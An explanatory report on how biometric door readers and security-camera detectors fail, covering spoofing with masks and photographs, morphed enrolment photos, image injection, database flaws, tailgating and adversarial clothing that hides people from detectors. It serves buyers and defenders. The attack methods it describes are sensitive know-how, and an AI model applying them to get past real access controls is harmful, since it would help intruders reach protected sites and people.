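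A system that checks several traits forces an attacker to copy each of them. If a fake face and a fake fingerprint each got past the reader 10% of the time, and the two outcomes were independent, both would succeed 1% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because an attacker skilled enough to make one good fake may well be able to make two. Requiring both checks also turns away more genuine employees. If each check wrongly refuses 1% of them, together they refuse nearly 2%.

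### Two error rates and the trade between them

The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of one type that PAD wrongly accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that PAD wrongly flags as attacks. In NIST's test, each algorithm gave every image a score between −1 and +1, with higher scores for more suspicious images. For a threshold T,

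APCER(T) = attacks scoring below T / all attacks of that type

BPCER(T) = genuine presentations scoring T or higher / all genuine presentations

With a higher threshold T, the system wrongly flags fewer honest users but misses more fakes. When T was set to flag 1% of genuine faces, an algorithm from the Korean developer Kakao Brain missed 7% of one type of attack. Reducing the misses to 1% meant flagging 10.5% of genuine faces.

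A product can rank best or worst depending on which error rate the threshold is set to limit. Against the same type of attack, an algorithm from the British firm iProov had the best result when misses were limited to 1%, flagging only 6.9% of genuine faces. When NIST instead limited false alarms to 1%, the algorithm missed every attack. It had failed to process 1.6% of the genuine pictures, and NIST counts such failures as alarms, so no useful threshold could meet the limit.

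Testers have to calculate APCER separately for each type of attack because an attacker would choose the type most likely to succeed. An average over a thousand easy photographs and ten difficult masks would look excellent even if every mask fooled the system.

Nor does a low APCER alone give the chance of entry, since a fake that passes PAD still has to match:

chance of entry = APCER × share of accepted fakes that match

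If presentation attack detection (PAD) misses 7% of spoofs (an APCER of 7%) and 90% of those match the enrolled person, about 6% of spoofing attempts would succeed. That is far lower than without PAD, but roughly 6,000 times the success rate of an impostor who presents their own biometric to a system with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000.

BPCER can have the largest effect on a door's daily operation. At the site with 2,000,000 genuine attempts a year, a BPCER of 1% would mean 20,000 wrongly flagged attempts, about seven times the number of false rejections from the best matching software. If ten people a year tried to spoof the reader and PAD caught nine, about one alarm in 2,200 would be for a real attack.

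### What NIST found in 2023

Ngan and colleagues tested 82 algorithms that 45 developers submitted in January and February 2023. NIST ran them on stored pictures and videos of about 20,000 attacks of nine types and 21,000 genuine presentations, not on live people at a reader. The results are more than three years old and describe prototypes, but they show how unevenly the algorithms performed.

| Attack in the impersonation task | Best APCER | Median APCER | APCER of four algorithms combined |
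|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph or screen | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| The same, cropped to hide edges and hands | 0.5% | 41% | 0% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 82% | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 90% | 0.4% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 92% | 10% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 89% | 0.6% |

All the figures are for a BPCER of 1%, and the median is taken across the 82 algorithms. NIST withheld the descriptions of attacks that few or no developers could detect well, although all of those attacks are publicly documented.

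The gap between the best and the median algorithm is the most useful result in the table for a buyer. Several developers' algorithms detected nearly all photographs, the simplest kind of fake, while the typical algorithm missed two in five photographs and four in five silicone masks. Some of the worst figures come from software that, like iProov's, could not meet the 1% limit on false alarms, but a site that needs such a limit would have the same problem. A statement that a reader "includes liveness detection" therefore gives a buyer almost no information.

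The original photographs usually showed the edge of the paper or tablet and the hands holding it. When the photographs were cropped to show only the printed face, the miss rate of an algorithm from CyberLink, a Taiwanese company, rose from 1.6% to 60%. The algorithm had apparently relied more on the surroundings than on the printed face. Yet it was the best of all against undisclosed types 4 and 7, so a site could not have guessed this weakness from the algorithm's other results.

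Ngan and colleagues combined four strong algorithms, from CyberLink, ID R&D, Kakao Brain and the Saudi firm STCON, by adding up their scores. Misses fell from 7% to 0.4% for undisclosed type 1, presumably because the algorithms failed on different images. For type 4 the gain was small, from 13% to 10%. These figures may slightly overstate the benefit, since NIST chose the four for their performance in the same test. The combination was also less reliable against evasion. It missed 15% of cropped photographs, while the best single algorithm missed 6%.

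Using the four algorithms together would also slow entry. On NIST's machines, each took between 2.0 and 3.7 seconds to judge one image, or about 11 seconds in total if run one after another. Even run in parallel, they would keep each employee waiting nearly four seconds. That delay might be acceptable at an airport kiosk, but it would soon cause a queue at a busy staff entrance.

Video did not reliably improve detection. NIST tested 79 impersonation attacks as both videos and stills. With missed attacks held to 1%, one algorithm from Kasikorn Labs in Thailand wrongly flagged 19% of genuine stills but only 2% of genuine videos. With false alarms held to 1%, Kakao Brain's algorithm missed 1% of the attacks as stills and 4% as videos, a difference of only two or three attacks.

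Ngan and colleagues also made a first check of whether PAD wrongly flags some groups more often than others. They set each algorithm's threshold to flag about 3% of white men, then compared the rates for other groups by race and sex. The rates varied across algorithms, without the consistent pattern found in matching software's false matches.

The test measured what software can do with a picture from an ordinary camera. It left out depth sensing, infrared light, challenge and response, and injection attacks. Border agencies and passport offices often have only such a picture, but a company that makes door readers can choose its own sensors.

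### Honest users in poor light

PAD can also fail when nobody is attacking. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of nine commercial PAD products, eight of them already in operational use. These products check the selfies that people take at home to open a bank account or apply for a government service. In September 2024, 634 paid volunteers photographed themselves with three smartphone models. The vendors had set their products to target a BPCER of 1%, and the researchers checked whether each product's BPCER stayed below 3% on every phone.

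Seven of the nine products met the benchmark in office light when a member of staff guided the volunteer. Four met it when an app took the picture automatically. In low light, only one did. Some products did much worse on particular phones than their averages suggest. One flagged almost no genuine users in office light, but in low light it flagged 66% of them on an iPhone and only 4% on a Samsung phone. Another flagged 44% of genuine users on one phone even in office light.

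In a statistical model of the results, a typical product has a BPCER of 1.4% in office light, 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light. The increase with automatic capture may not be due to automation alone, because the lighting in that part of the experiment was also warmer in colour and came more from the front.

These were not door readers. A fixed reader avoids the variation between phones, but it must still work in bad weather, when a lamp fails and when an employee arrives before dawn. The volunteers made no attacks, so the experiment measured BPCER but not APCER, and software that accepted every photograph and mask would have had a perfect score. The two rates are linked in practice, however. Howard and colleagues warn that owners of a fragile system may loosen its threshold to stop complaints, which would weaken security all day even though the problem occurs at night.

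### Fakes the software has not met

Most PAD software learns from examples of attacks, but an attacker can use a kind of fake that was not among them. Software that has learned to recognise the shimmer of one tablet screen, for example, may be poor at detecting a silicone mask. Researchers call the ability to cope with new fakes, cameras and lighting generalisation. *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) describes it as the field's central challenge, because the fine details that give a fake away vary with the setting.

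Some researchers train detectors only on genuine faces and treat anything unusual as an attack, which avoids the need for a complete catalogue of fakes. However, a genuine face in bad light is also unusual, so the detector may reject it. Others link images with written descriptions of the traces that fakes leave. This generalises better than learning from images alone, but the output is still usually a verdict with no explanation, so a guard cannot tell whether the software found the edge of a mask or a shadow.

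Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, tested five research models on a fake that none had been trained on, a stretchable nylon mask printed with another person's face. They collected 3,760 genuine images of 100 people and 51,218 attack images of 28 masks, worn by people and mannequins. They reported the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where APCER and BPCER are the same.

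When people wore the masks on their faces, the best model had an average equal error rate of 1.95% and the worst 17.4%. Across all the arrangements, including masks on the back of the head, the averages reached 28.4%. Good generalisation is therefore possible, but it depends on the training data. The researchers trained four versions of each model on different combinations of public image collections, and the worst model's error rates varied by more than their average, so the same design could be useful or nearly useless depending on which images its developers had.

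The experiment used phone images and no commercial product. It measured only whether PAD detected the masks, not whether a matcher would accept the wearer as the person printed on the nylon. A mask on the back of the head might get past PAD without matching anyone.

T-shirts printed with faces are the clearest case of an attack that general PAD detects poorly but a simple special check detects well. The traveller in the David Bowie shirt wasn't trying to fool the system, but Ibsen and colleagues tested shirts worn for that purpose. Their collection has 1,608 attack images of 100 shirts worn by eight people, and 152 genuine images of 19 people. Three open-source face detectors found the printed face more than 99% of the time on average. In an earlier experiment with the same shirts, two matchers accepted about 99% of attacks in which the attacker knew the reference photograph, as he might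 from a stolen identity document. The best general PAD method had an equal error rate of about 12.5%.

The new check uses the position of the face and ignores its texture. It locates the person and the face separately, then measures how far the top of the lowest face is below the top of the person. This distance is small for a real face and much larger for a face on a shirt, and it separated every attack from every genuine image in the collection.

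The perfect result calls for some caution because it comes from one collection of pictures, taken in a bright room against a plain white wall. Zero errors among 19 people is also compatible with a noticeable error rate among 2,000. The check assumes that only one person is in view, which suits a border gate better than a busy lobby. A printed face at head height would also pass it, so Ibsen and colleagues propose it as an addition to ordinary PAD. They did not test any door readers. The check is cheap and needs only an ordinary camera, though, and a site could ask its supplier whether the reader examines the whole scene or just the cropped face.

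*Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) makes the boldest claim of the recent papers, that one attack can defeat matchers, PAD and detectors of morphs (pictures that blend two people) at the same time. The attack lays one person's face over another's by adapting Pepper's ghost, a Victorian stage illusion in which glass reflects a figure into the audience's view. The test used five open-source matchers, three PAD models and 8,482 video frames based on 100 people. With the attack at full strength, the PAD models accepted about 80% to 95% of attack frames.

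The evidence for the PAD part of the claim is weak. The experiment used no living subjects, and its "genuine" faces were photographs on a laptop screen. PAD should have flagged these as screen replays even without the ghost, but the three models accepted 90% to 95% of them. Two of the models accepted fewer images once the ghost was added. The experiment therefore shows that these models are bad at recognising a laptop screen, but it does not show whether the illusion would deceive working PAD. Fitzsimmons and Czajka argue that living subjects would not have changed their conclusions, but the high acceptance of plain screen images is a reason to test living subjects.

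In the headline matching result, one matcher accepted 32.75% of attack frames as somebody else, but only 6.7% as the person whose face the attacker had projected. Most of the other accepted frames matched a third person who had no part in the attack. The threshold allowed an FMR of 5%, which is 5,000 times as high as 1 in 100,000. Stray matches are unsurprising at that setting, since a search through 100 faces would return a match for about 99% of strangers if the comparisons were independent.

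In the attack's best result, the matcher accepted 9.3% of frames as the intended target, or 7.3% at the stricter FMR of 1%. These low rates are more worrying than they look, because a door reader that keeps comparing frames until one matches would give the attacker many chances in a few seconds. At the 1% setting, 27 of the 100 videos contained at least one frame that the matcher accepted as the target. However, this result depends on a threshold far looser than a secure door should use.

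None of the three papers on new attacks tested a commercial door reader. Howard and colleagues tested commercial products, but on phones and without attacks. The research is good evidence that PAD often fails on unfamiliar material, but it is a poor guide to how often a particular door reader would fail.

### Whether special sensors solve the problem

The best answer to unfamiliar fakes may be to rely less on appearance. A photograph is flat however it is printed or lit, so a depth sensor can reject it without having seen a similar fake before. Infrared sensing works similarly, since a screen that shows a convincing face in visible light usually gives off little infrared. Manasa and colleagues accept that three-dimensional and multispectral systems resist attacks better, and attribute the dominance of ordinary cameras to cost and simplicity.

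An attacker can find a photograph of an employee online and show it on a phone he already owns. If the reader measures depth, the attacker needs an object with the shape of a face, which usually takes more money and preparation and is harder to explain to a passing guard. The site also controls the camera and the lighting, unlike a bank checking selfies. These are strong arguments for dedicated hardware at a door, and NIST's 2023 results may well understate what a well-designed door reader can do.

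But a depth sensor can check that something is shaped like a face without checking that it is shaped like the cardholder's face, and masks pass the first check. A nylon mask takes its shape from the wearer's own head, so the sensor would measure a plausible nose. The nylon experiment used ordinary colour images, so it does not show whether a depth sensor would detect the mask. Comparing the measured shape with a three-dimensional record of the employee would be a stricter test, but it would require a more elaborate enrolment.

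The T-shirt results show that depth data may not be enough to detect an attack. The earlier experiment used a camera with a depth sensor, and some of the PAD methods analysed its measurements, but the best method still had an equal error rate of 12.5%. Cloth on a body is not flat, and Ibsen and colleagues note that a wearer can give the printed face enough relief to fool some depth-based PAD. The check that finally worked used colour images and the position of the face.

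Fitzsimmons and Czajka go further and suggest that even some three-dimensional sensors could not distinguish a reflected face from a real one. They tested only a model that estimates depth from an ordinary picture, not depth-sensing hardware, so their experiment does not support that part of the claim.

A reader with special sensors that reliably rejects flat images stops the casual attacker with a phone, who is probably the most common kind. Someone prepared to commission a mask remains a threat, and may be the main one for a laboratory or an ammunition store. Such a site needs APCER figures for masks on the reader it intends to buy, a card requirement, and preferably a person within sight of the door.

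### Fingerprints, irises and veins

Copies can fool other biometric systems as well as face recognition, because a matcher compares patterns and a faithful copy has the right one. Ngan and colleagues list artificial "gummy" fingers among the known attacks and cite a 2002 experiment with them. People leave fingerprints on the things they touch, so the pattern is less secret than it seems. Union Biometrics' army scanners check for a heartbeat in the finger. This should expose a fake that is detached from any body, but a thin covering on a living finger is harder to detect, much like a silicone mask on a living face.

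Attacks on iris readers include photographs of the eye and patterned contact lenses. A photograph is flat and its pupil does not react to light, and presentation attack detection (PAD) software can check for both signs. A contact lens sits on a real eye that moves and blinks, so the software has to recognise the lens itself. An attacker can evade identification with a lens that hides their own iris pattern, but needs a lens with a particular employee's pattern to impersonate that person.

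Vein patterns do not appear in ordinary photographs, but this protects employees only until someone records the pattern. A copy that looked right in infrared light could still match, and the vein reader would need another sign, such as blood flow, to reject it. An employee cannot replace a copied fingerprint or vein pattern, whereas a site can cancel a stolen card in a minute. NIST's face results cannot replace tests of vein, iris or fingerprint readers, since each type uses different sensors and must detect different fakes.

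## Entry without deceiving the face reader

The wrong person can get in even if the face reader matches every face correctly and recognises every mask. They may have registered under a false name, altered the reader's records, followed an employee through the door, or used a stolen card at the entrance for people the reader refuses. The error rates for matching and presentation attack detection (PAD) do not count entries by these routes.

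### A false name at registration

Before a site stores a newcomer's face, a person or a system has to check the identity document that goes with it. If a forged driving licence passes, the site enrols the impostor's real face under the false name, and he needs no disguise after that. PAD correctly detects a living person, and the matcher correctly matches him to the record. A background check may not help, because it examines the name and numbers that the applicant supplies, and it comes back clean if they belong to a real person with no criminal record.

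The US Department of Homeland Security tested software that checks such documents in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. Its contractors at the Maryland Test Facility ran seven products on identity documents from Maryland and California and on forgeries that a departmental laboratory helped supply. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, four of the seven rejected too many genuine documents to meet the department's minimum standard, and five accepted too many forgeries. Microblink, one of the companies tested, says the standard is an error rate of 10%.

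The department published the results under numbers instead of names, but two companies with good results identified themselves. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that Microblink's product accepted 0.88% of forgeries and rejected 3.15% of genuine documents. Incode's product rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.79% of forgeries. An unnamed product rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted more than 10% of forgeries, so it was over three times as likely to accept a forgery as a genuine document.

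A site enrolling 2,000 people would wrongly reject about 63 of them with Microblink's product and 12 with Incode's. If ten impostors applied with forgeries like those in the test, Microblink's product would pass about 0.09 of them on average and Incode's about 1.4. Even with Microblink's product, each impostor would have a nearly 1 in 100 chance of being enrolled. An impostor who tries the door with a stolen card and his own face has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting in, at the threshold used earlier. A forged document takes more effort than a stolen card, but it gives lasting access.

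The Rally tested remote checks. A clerk in a pass office can handle the document, compare it with the person holding it, and sometimes ask the issuer whether it is valid. These are good reasons to register people in person. Software is now better at matching a face to a document than at confirming that the document is real. In the same Rally, ten of 16 selfie-matching products met the minimum standard, a better result than the document checkers achieved.

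### One photograph that matches two people

A genuine document can also carry a false photograph. A morph is a single picture that blends two or more faces. If an applicant gets one onto a passport or into an employer's records, two people can use the same identity. Ngan and Grother (2025) note in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* that morphing tools are widely available and need little expertise. Morphs are hardest for officials to notice when the two people are the same sex and similar in age and race.

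The three-number templates that illustrated face matching earlier also show why software accepts both people. The employee's template was (3, 4, 0) and the stranger's was (0, 3, 4). They score 0.48 against each other, well below the threshold of 0.8. Adding the two lists gives (3, 7, 4), which points exactly halfway between them. The employee's score against this blend is

s = (3 × 3 + 4 × 7 + 0 × 4) / (5 × √74) = 37 / 43.0 = 0.86

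The stranger's score is also 0.86, so both pass. Real software blends the pictures, not the templates, and the result may not fall exactly halfway, but it can still be close enough to both. Two people who scored only 0.28 against each other would each score 0.8 against a blend halfway between them, just enough to pass. The face reader can therefore accept two people on one photograph even if it can easily tell them apart.

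NIST's *FATE MORPH* defines vulnerability as the share of morphs that match both of the people in them. At a 2026 workshop, Mei Ngan of NIST presented the trend for five leading developers. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that their ordinary miss rates had fallen markedly over seven years, while their vulnerability to morphs had improved little if at all.

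Separate software can look for morphs. A single-image detector searches the suspect photograph for traces of blending, such as inconsistent skin texture or odd shapes around the iris. A differential detector compares the suspect photograph with another that is known to be genuine, usually one taken live. NIST gave these results for the best detectors in August 2025, with the single-image figure for familiar software measured at a false alarm rate of 1%:

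| Detector | Morphs from software it was trained on | Morphs from other software |
|---|---|---|
| Single-image | up to 100% detected | can fall well below 40% |
| Differential | 72% to 90% across the methods tested | 72% to 90% across the methods tested |

Single-image detectors struggle with unfamiliar morphs, as PAD does with unfamiliar masks. Differential detectors depend less on traces of a particular morphing program because they usually build on face recognition and compare identities. Both types have improved. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020) tested early single-image detectors at the same false alarm rate. The detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs, except for a University of Bologna program that missed only 5% of morphs made with the university's own techniques.

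Nobody knows how common morphs are. The known cases were discovered through ordinary border and immigration work, and Ngan and Grother cite one in which activists got a photomontage into a passport. Suppose that one of a site's 2,000 enrolment photographs is a morph. A detector that catches 72% of morphs and wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs would probably catch it, and would also raise about 20 false alarms. A badge office could investigate 20 cases once, but if the site ran the same check on all 2,000,000 entries a year, it would get about 20,000 false alarms.

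Ngan and Grother suggest that a border gate with morph detection might use a slightly less strict face matcher to limit total refusals, accepting that more impostors may pass. At the workshop, Ngan proposed starting more cautiously, with detectors running in the background and staff investigating flagged cases afterwards.

The differential detector needs a trustworthy live photograph of the applicant, but it is simpler for an employer who has one to enrol it and discard the photograph the applicant supplied. Ngan and Grother consider photography in front of a trained attendant one of the most effective defences. An unattended photo booth is less safe because it needs PAD to stop someone from showing it a morph on a tablet.

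The site can search a newcomer's live photograph against its existing records to check whether they are already enrolled under another name, which the photograph alone does not reveal. The search can also help expose a morph, which may match two different people with scores that are high but lower than usual. Such a result needs human review, because twins, ageing and poor pictures can also produce unusual scores.

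### Images that never pass through the lens

If employees can enrol from home on their phones, the employer also faces injection attacks. The attacker bypasses the lens either by using software that imitates a camera or by replacing a real camera's images on their way to the matcher. *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025) lists stolen recordings, altered video such as face swaps, and wholly synthetic faces among the material that attackers inject. PAD that checks for a screen's pixel pattern won't find one, because the attacker doesn't hold a screen up to the camera.

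Kévin Carta edited the European specification for testing defences against injection attacks and runs a laboratory that sells such tests. He argues that attackers turned to injection because the best liveness detection now catches screens easily. That is plausible for the best products, but not for the typical algorithm in NIST's 2023 test. Carta also cites a 783% increase in injection attacks in 2024. That figure comes from iProov, which sells defences, and it covers remote identity checks, so it doesn't show how often anyone attacks a door this way.

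A fixed reader should be harder to attack than a phone because the employer owns the camera and can run the cable on the protected side of the wall, while a bank has to accept images from a customer's own device. But an attacker who reaches the data path can repeat the attack without making a new mask each time. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports a warning from the European Association for Biometrics that border systems may become more exposed as they rely more on digital transmission.

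To protect images on their way to the software, a camera can sign them cryptographically so that the software can verify their source. Experts in the association consider this possible but do not expect it to become mandatory soon, partly because so many consumer cameras are unprotected. An employer buying its own readers can still ask for it. Software can also check the images for signs of a replayed recording or manipulation, though it may miss new kinds of attack.

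The European specification, CEN/TS 18099, dates from November 2024. It has three levels of testing, which differ in factors such as the number of attacks and days of work. Laboratory staff look for an attack that gets through, then try to reproduce it and rate its difficulty. According to Biometric Update, this was still the only formal specification in operation in July 2026. The international standard that builds on it, ISO/IEC 25456, is at an early stage, and ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* lists it as a working draft.

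Both documents cover images inserted between the camera and the software that processes them. They do not cover an attacker who edits the stored record, changes the similarity score or overrides the decision. A face reader could therefore pass the European test even if an outsider can edit its list of authorised people.

The security company Kaspersky (2024) found 24 flaws in a door terminal from ZKTeco, whose biometric readers are used at offices, hospitals, and nuclear and chemical plants. Some flaws let an attacker copy stored photographs and other user data, and others let an attacker add an unauthorised person to the database. Still others gave an attacker complete control of the device, which could then be used to reach the rest of the network. The terminal also accepted QR codes, and a flaw in how it handled them let someone in without a face check.

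Adding an intruder to the database has the same effect as enrolling him with a forged document, but doesn't require deceiving a clerk. The intruder shows his own face, and the terminal correctly finds it on the list.

Kaspersky described what an attacker could do and reported no break-ins. It told ZKTeco about the flaws before publishing them, but when it published, it did not know whether ZKTeco had fixed them. It recommended ordinary computer security measures: installing updates, replacing default passwords, using QR codes as little as possible and keeping the readers on a separate part of the network. A buyer comparing readers by their face-matching scores could easily overlook both the flaws and these precautions.

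### What a leak costs

A site that stores biometric records also has to protect them. In August 2019, two researchers working with the privacy company vpnMentor found they could reach the databases of BioStar 2, an access-control system from the South Korean firm Suprema. Biometric Update's *Millions of unencrypted biometric fingerprint and face records exposed to web* reports that 27.8 million records were exposed, including more than a million fingerprint records, as well as face data and unencrypted passwords. The researchers could also change entries and add new ones. They told Suprema on 7 August, and the exposure ended on 13 August.

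In BBC's *Biostar 2*, Suprema said that an investigation had found no sign of anyone downloading the data and that far fewer users were affected than the public had been led to believe. The number of records does not show how many people were affected, since one person can have many records. Hunton's *Belgian DPA to Further Investigate Data Breach* gives a more solid figure for one customer, reporting that the compromised data included about 2,000 fingerprints of employees of Adecco Belgium, an employment agency that had notified the country's data protection authority. Ingersoll (2019), in *Suprema Says Biometric Data Not at Risk, Contradicting Regulator*, adds that Suprema still did not know how many customers the incident had affected.

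David Stevens of the Belgian authority pointed out that an employee can change a leaked password but not a leaked fingerprint. The site can replace the template so that the old one no longer works there, for example by enrolling everyone again with software that turns the same finger into different numbers. But a copied image of the fingerprint still shows the ridges that the new template must match to recognize the employee's real finger.

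A leak helps an attacker more if the data was secret before, so leaked fingerprint images do more damage than leaked photographs of faces that are already public. In either case, a site should assume that attackers can get a copy, and should rely on PAD and a protected data path to stop them from using it.

A site can also store the template on the employee's card. The reader takes the template from the card, compares it with a live image of the face and then deletes both. The site then has no central file of faces to lose, and a stolen card exposes only one person's template. Some passports similarly store the holder's fingerprints or iris scans.

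The issuer needs to digitally sign the template on each card, or a thief could replace it with his own and pass the face check. The signature lets the reader detect the change, though someone who controls the issuing system can still produce a valid card in a false name. Storing templates only on cards also rules out entry by face alone, since there is no list of templates to search. Employees who forget their cards need another way in, and the site has to keep a list of cancelled cards that every reader can check.

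### Two people on one authorisation

At an ordinary door, the face reader controls the lock but not how many people pass before the door shuts. Equipment to prevent tailgating therefore has to count people, which it can do in several ways.

An optical turnstile has rows of light beams across a lane. A person walking through breaks the beams in sequence, and software uses the order and timing to judge whether one person or two have passed. It may count a wheeled suitcase as a second person, or two people pressed together as one. A camera above the door can track each person's head and shoulders across a line. A depth camera does this better than an ordinary one because it can distinguish a person from a shadow. Low barriers and cameras mostly raise an alarm after someone has already got through. A full-height turnstile has room for only one person at a time, but it is slow, and people in wheelchairs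 can't use it.

At a two-door portal, an employee steps into a small chamber and the first door closes behind her. Sensors in the ceiling or floor check that she is alone, and a reader inside may check her face again. The second door opens only after she passes these checks. If the system detects two people, it keeps the second door shut and lets them back out.

Portals slow entry. If each passage took ten seconds, a portal would admit 180 people in half an hour, and a site where 2,000 staff arrive in that time would need 12 portals. Most sites would therefore reserve portals for a server room or a laboratory and use faster barriers at the main entrance.

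NIST publishes results for face matchers and PAD, but there are no comparable independent public measurements of how well turnstiles, portals or people-counting cameras detect tailgating. The available figures and claims come from vendors. Alcatraz, for example, says that its reader detects a second person, but not how many tailgaters it misses or how often it mistakes a rucksack for one. A buyer would need both rates, measured in a busy hour with people trying to get past.

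Even a good detector would raise many alarms about colleagues. Suppose the site with 2,000 staff has 8,000 entries a day, and in 160 of them one employee follows another through on a single authorisation. A system that detects 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other entries would produce about 222 alarms a day. Of these, 144 would be correct, but both people would be employees. If an intruder tailgated once a year, his alarm would be one of about 55,500 that year.

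An alarm is a weak defence at a busy entrance unless staff have stopped holding doors for each other. Where one intruder could do serious harm, a barrier that keeps the inner door shut is worth the delay. Such a barrier does not stop someone enrolled under a false name, who enters alone and passes every check.

### The way in after a refusal

Every site needs another way to admit people the reader wrongly rejects, usually a card, a PIN or a guard. If a card alone is enough, a thief with a stolen card can fail the face check and still get in. The thief's chances then depend on how soon the owner reports the card missing, not on the reader's false match rate.

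Adding a PIN makes the stolen card less useful, though colleagues can share PINs or watch them being entered. A guard can compare the person with the photograph on file and ask questions, but only if he has time. On the earlier estimates, the 2,000-person site would still have between 9 and 267 false refusals every working day after retries. With 9 a day, a refusal is unusual enough to deserve attention, but 267 would make refusals routine and put the guard under pressure to wave people through. Bad lighting at the reader can therefore weaken security by causing more false refusals, even if the reader never admits a stranger by mistake.

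A site can avoid much of this by making the alternative at least as strict as the normal route. In Ngan and Grother's example from remote enrolment, an applicant whose photograph looks like a morph has to go in person to a place with trained staff. Similarly, a site could send an employee refused at a door to a guard who checks both the card and the photograph on file and records who approved the entry. This delays honest people a little, and it works only if someone is on duty whenever the door is in use. The site also needs a separate plan for power and network failures, which can send the whole workforce to the alternative at once.

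An impostor refused by the face reader can also try the badge office. Staff sometimes have to enrol again because their faces change or they lose their cards, so the clerk may see the request as a repair to a faulty record. If the impostor persuades the clerk that the reader has stopped recognising him, he can have his own face stored under an employee's name and will no longer need the fallback to get in. Re-enrolment should therefore require the same checks as a first registration.

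## Cameras that look for intruders and weapons

An intruder who has climbed a fence or followed an employee through a door has no reason to go near a face reader, so the site relies on cameras and software called a detector to find him. The detector recognises people and guns in an open scene by their general appearance because, unlike a face matcher, it has no stored record of the individual.

A detector checks every camera's video many times a second, day and night, while a door reader runs only when someone steps up to it. Almost every scene the cameras record is harmless, so even a tiny error rate per frame can produce more false alarms than guards can check.

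### From a video frame to an alarm

Developers train a detector on pictures in which people have drawn boxes around objects and labelled them "person", "dog" or "gun". They adjust the network until its boxes and labels resemble the human ones. On a live camera, the software takes a frame, proposes many candidate boxes and gives each one a label and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Several boxes often cover the same person, so the software keeps the highest-scoring one and discards others that overlap it heavily. Engineers measure the overlap as intersection over union:

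IoU = area the two boxes share / total area the two boxes cover

If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels overlap by half their width, they share 5,000 pixels and together cover 15,000, so their IoU is about 0.33. Testers also use IoU to decide whether the software has found a person, by comparing its box with one that a human drew.

The software then drops every box that scores below a threshold. Suppose a frame yields three boxes labelled "person": an employee at 0.91, a coat on a hook at 0.55 and a man crouching behind a car at 0.35. With a threshold of 0.5, the software reports the employee and the coat but misses the man. Raising the threshold to 0.6 removes the coat and lowering it to 0.3 adds the man, but no threshold catches the man without also reporting the coat, because the coat scores higher.

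Most people on camera at an office belong there, so detecting a person does not by itself justify an alarm. Sites add rules, such as raising an alarm only for someone inside a fenced area after 10 p.m., or only when a detection lasts for several frames. The second rule filters out a moth on the lens that looks like a person in one frame but not the next. It can also miss an intruder who crosses a gap in half a second, or a gun that is visible only when someone fires it.

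### Six days of walking Marines

Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes the best-known failure of a person detector, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was developing a system called Squad X that would warn soldiers of people approaching. To supply training data, a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of it. On the seventh day, the developers challenged them to touch the system's robot without being detected.

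All eight Marines succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, and two approached under a cardboard box. Another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he approached.

Scharre attributes the failure to distributional shift, which means that the software was processing data unlike its training data. It had learned what a walking Marine looks like from six days of footage. A somersaulting Marine has no upright outline or regular stride, so a network trained on walkers may give him a low score, even though a human observer would recognise him at once. The software then reports no person, without warning that the scene is unfamiliar.

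The cardboard box is a slightly different problem, because a camera can't record a person who is completely covered. A human guard would still notice a box crossing a field. Software could too if it raised an alarm for anything moving in a closed area, but foxes, rain and blowing rubbish would also set it off. Engineers call these nuisance alarms, and avoiding them is a major reason for using a person detector.

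The story is a single anecdote that a DARPA official told Scharre, and it comes without error rates. Scharre himself said that the test was not indicative of what AI could do in 2023, and detectors have improved since. Developers can also train them on far more varied material than one squad's walks. But any intruder, like the Marines, can choose a disguise after the training has ended.

### Clothing that hides its wearer

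Tests of newer detectors use printed clothing instead of the cardboard box. Researchers use a computer to design an "adversarial" pattern, which lowers the detector's confidence that the wearer is a person, and then print it on fabric.

In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) tested patterns on a simulated person placed in street scenes with sun, rain, dusk and darkness. YOLOv5, a widely used detector, missed 12.8% of figures in random camouflage, 12.6% of those wearing a patch published in 2019, and 97.5% of those with the new pattern over the whole outfit. Several of the researchers work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, which suggests that the interest is also military.

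Distance made a large difference:

| Distance from the camera | Missed, random camouflage | Missed, new pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 16.8% | 95.9% |
| 6 m | 30.1% | 93.0% |
| 9 m | 32.2% | 60.8% |

At 9 metres the pattern is less effective, probably because its details blur, but the detector also misses nearly a third of people in random camouflage at that range. The researchers had shrunk the images to 416 pixels square. Sharper images could improve detection, but they might also show the pattern more clearly. Many security cameras cover distances well beyond 9 metres, and the test does not show how well the pattern or the detector works at those distances.

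Simulations can overstate how well an attack works, so the researchers also made the clothes and filmed people wearing them. From most viewing angles, the detector missed the wearer more than 90% of the time, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect.

An intruder has to stay undetected for a whole approach, which is harder than being missed in one frame. If the detector finds him in 2.5% of frames, and each frame is an independent chance, it will find him at least once in 100 frames about 92% of the time. If the site requires detections in three consecutive frames before raising an alarm, the chance of an alarm falls to about 0.15%. Neither figure is a prediction, because neighbouring frames look alike and so aren't independent. But a rule meant to filter out false alarms from moths can also help an intruder wearing clothing printed to fool the detector.

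*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) states the usual assumption about these patterns, that the attacker has complete knowledge of one detector while making the pattern and then hopes it will work on others. An intruder at a real site may not know what software is running.

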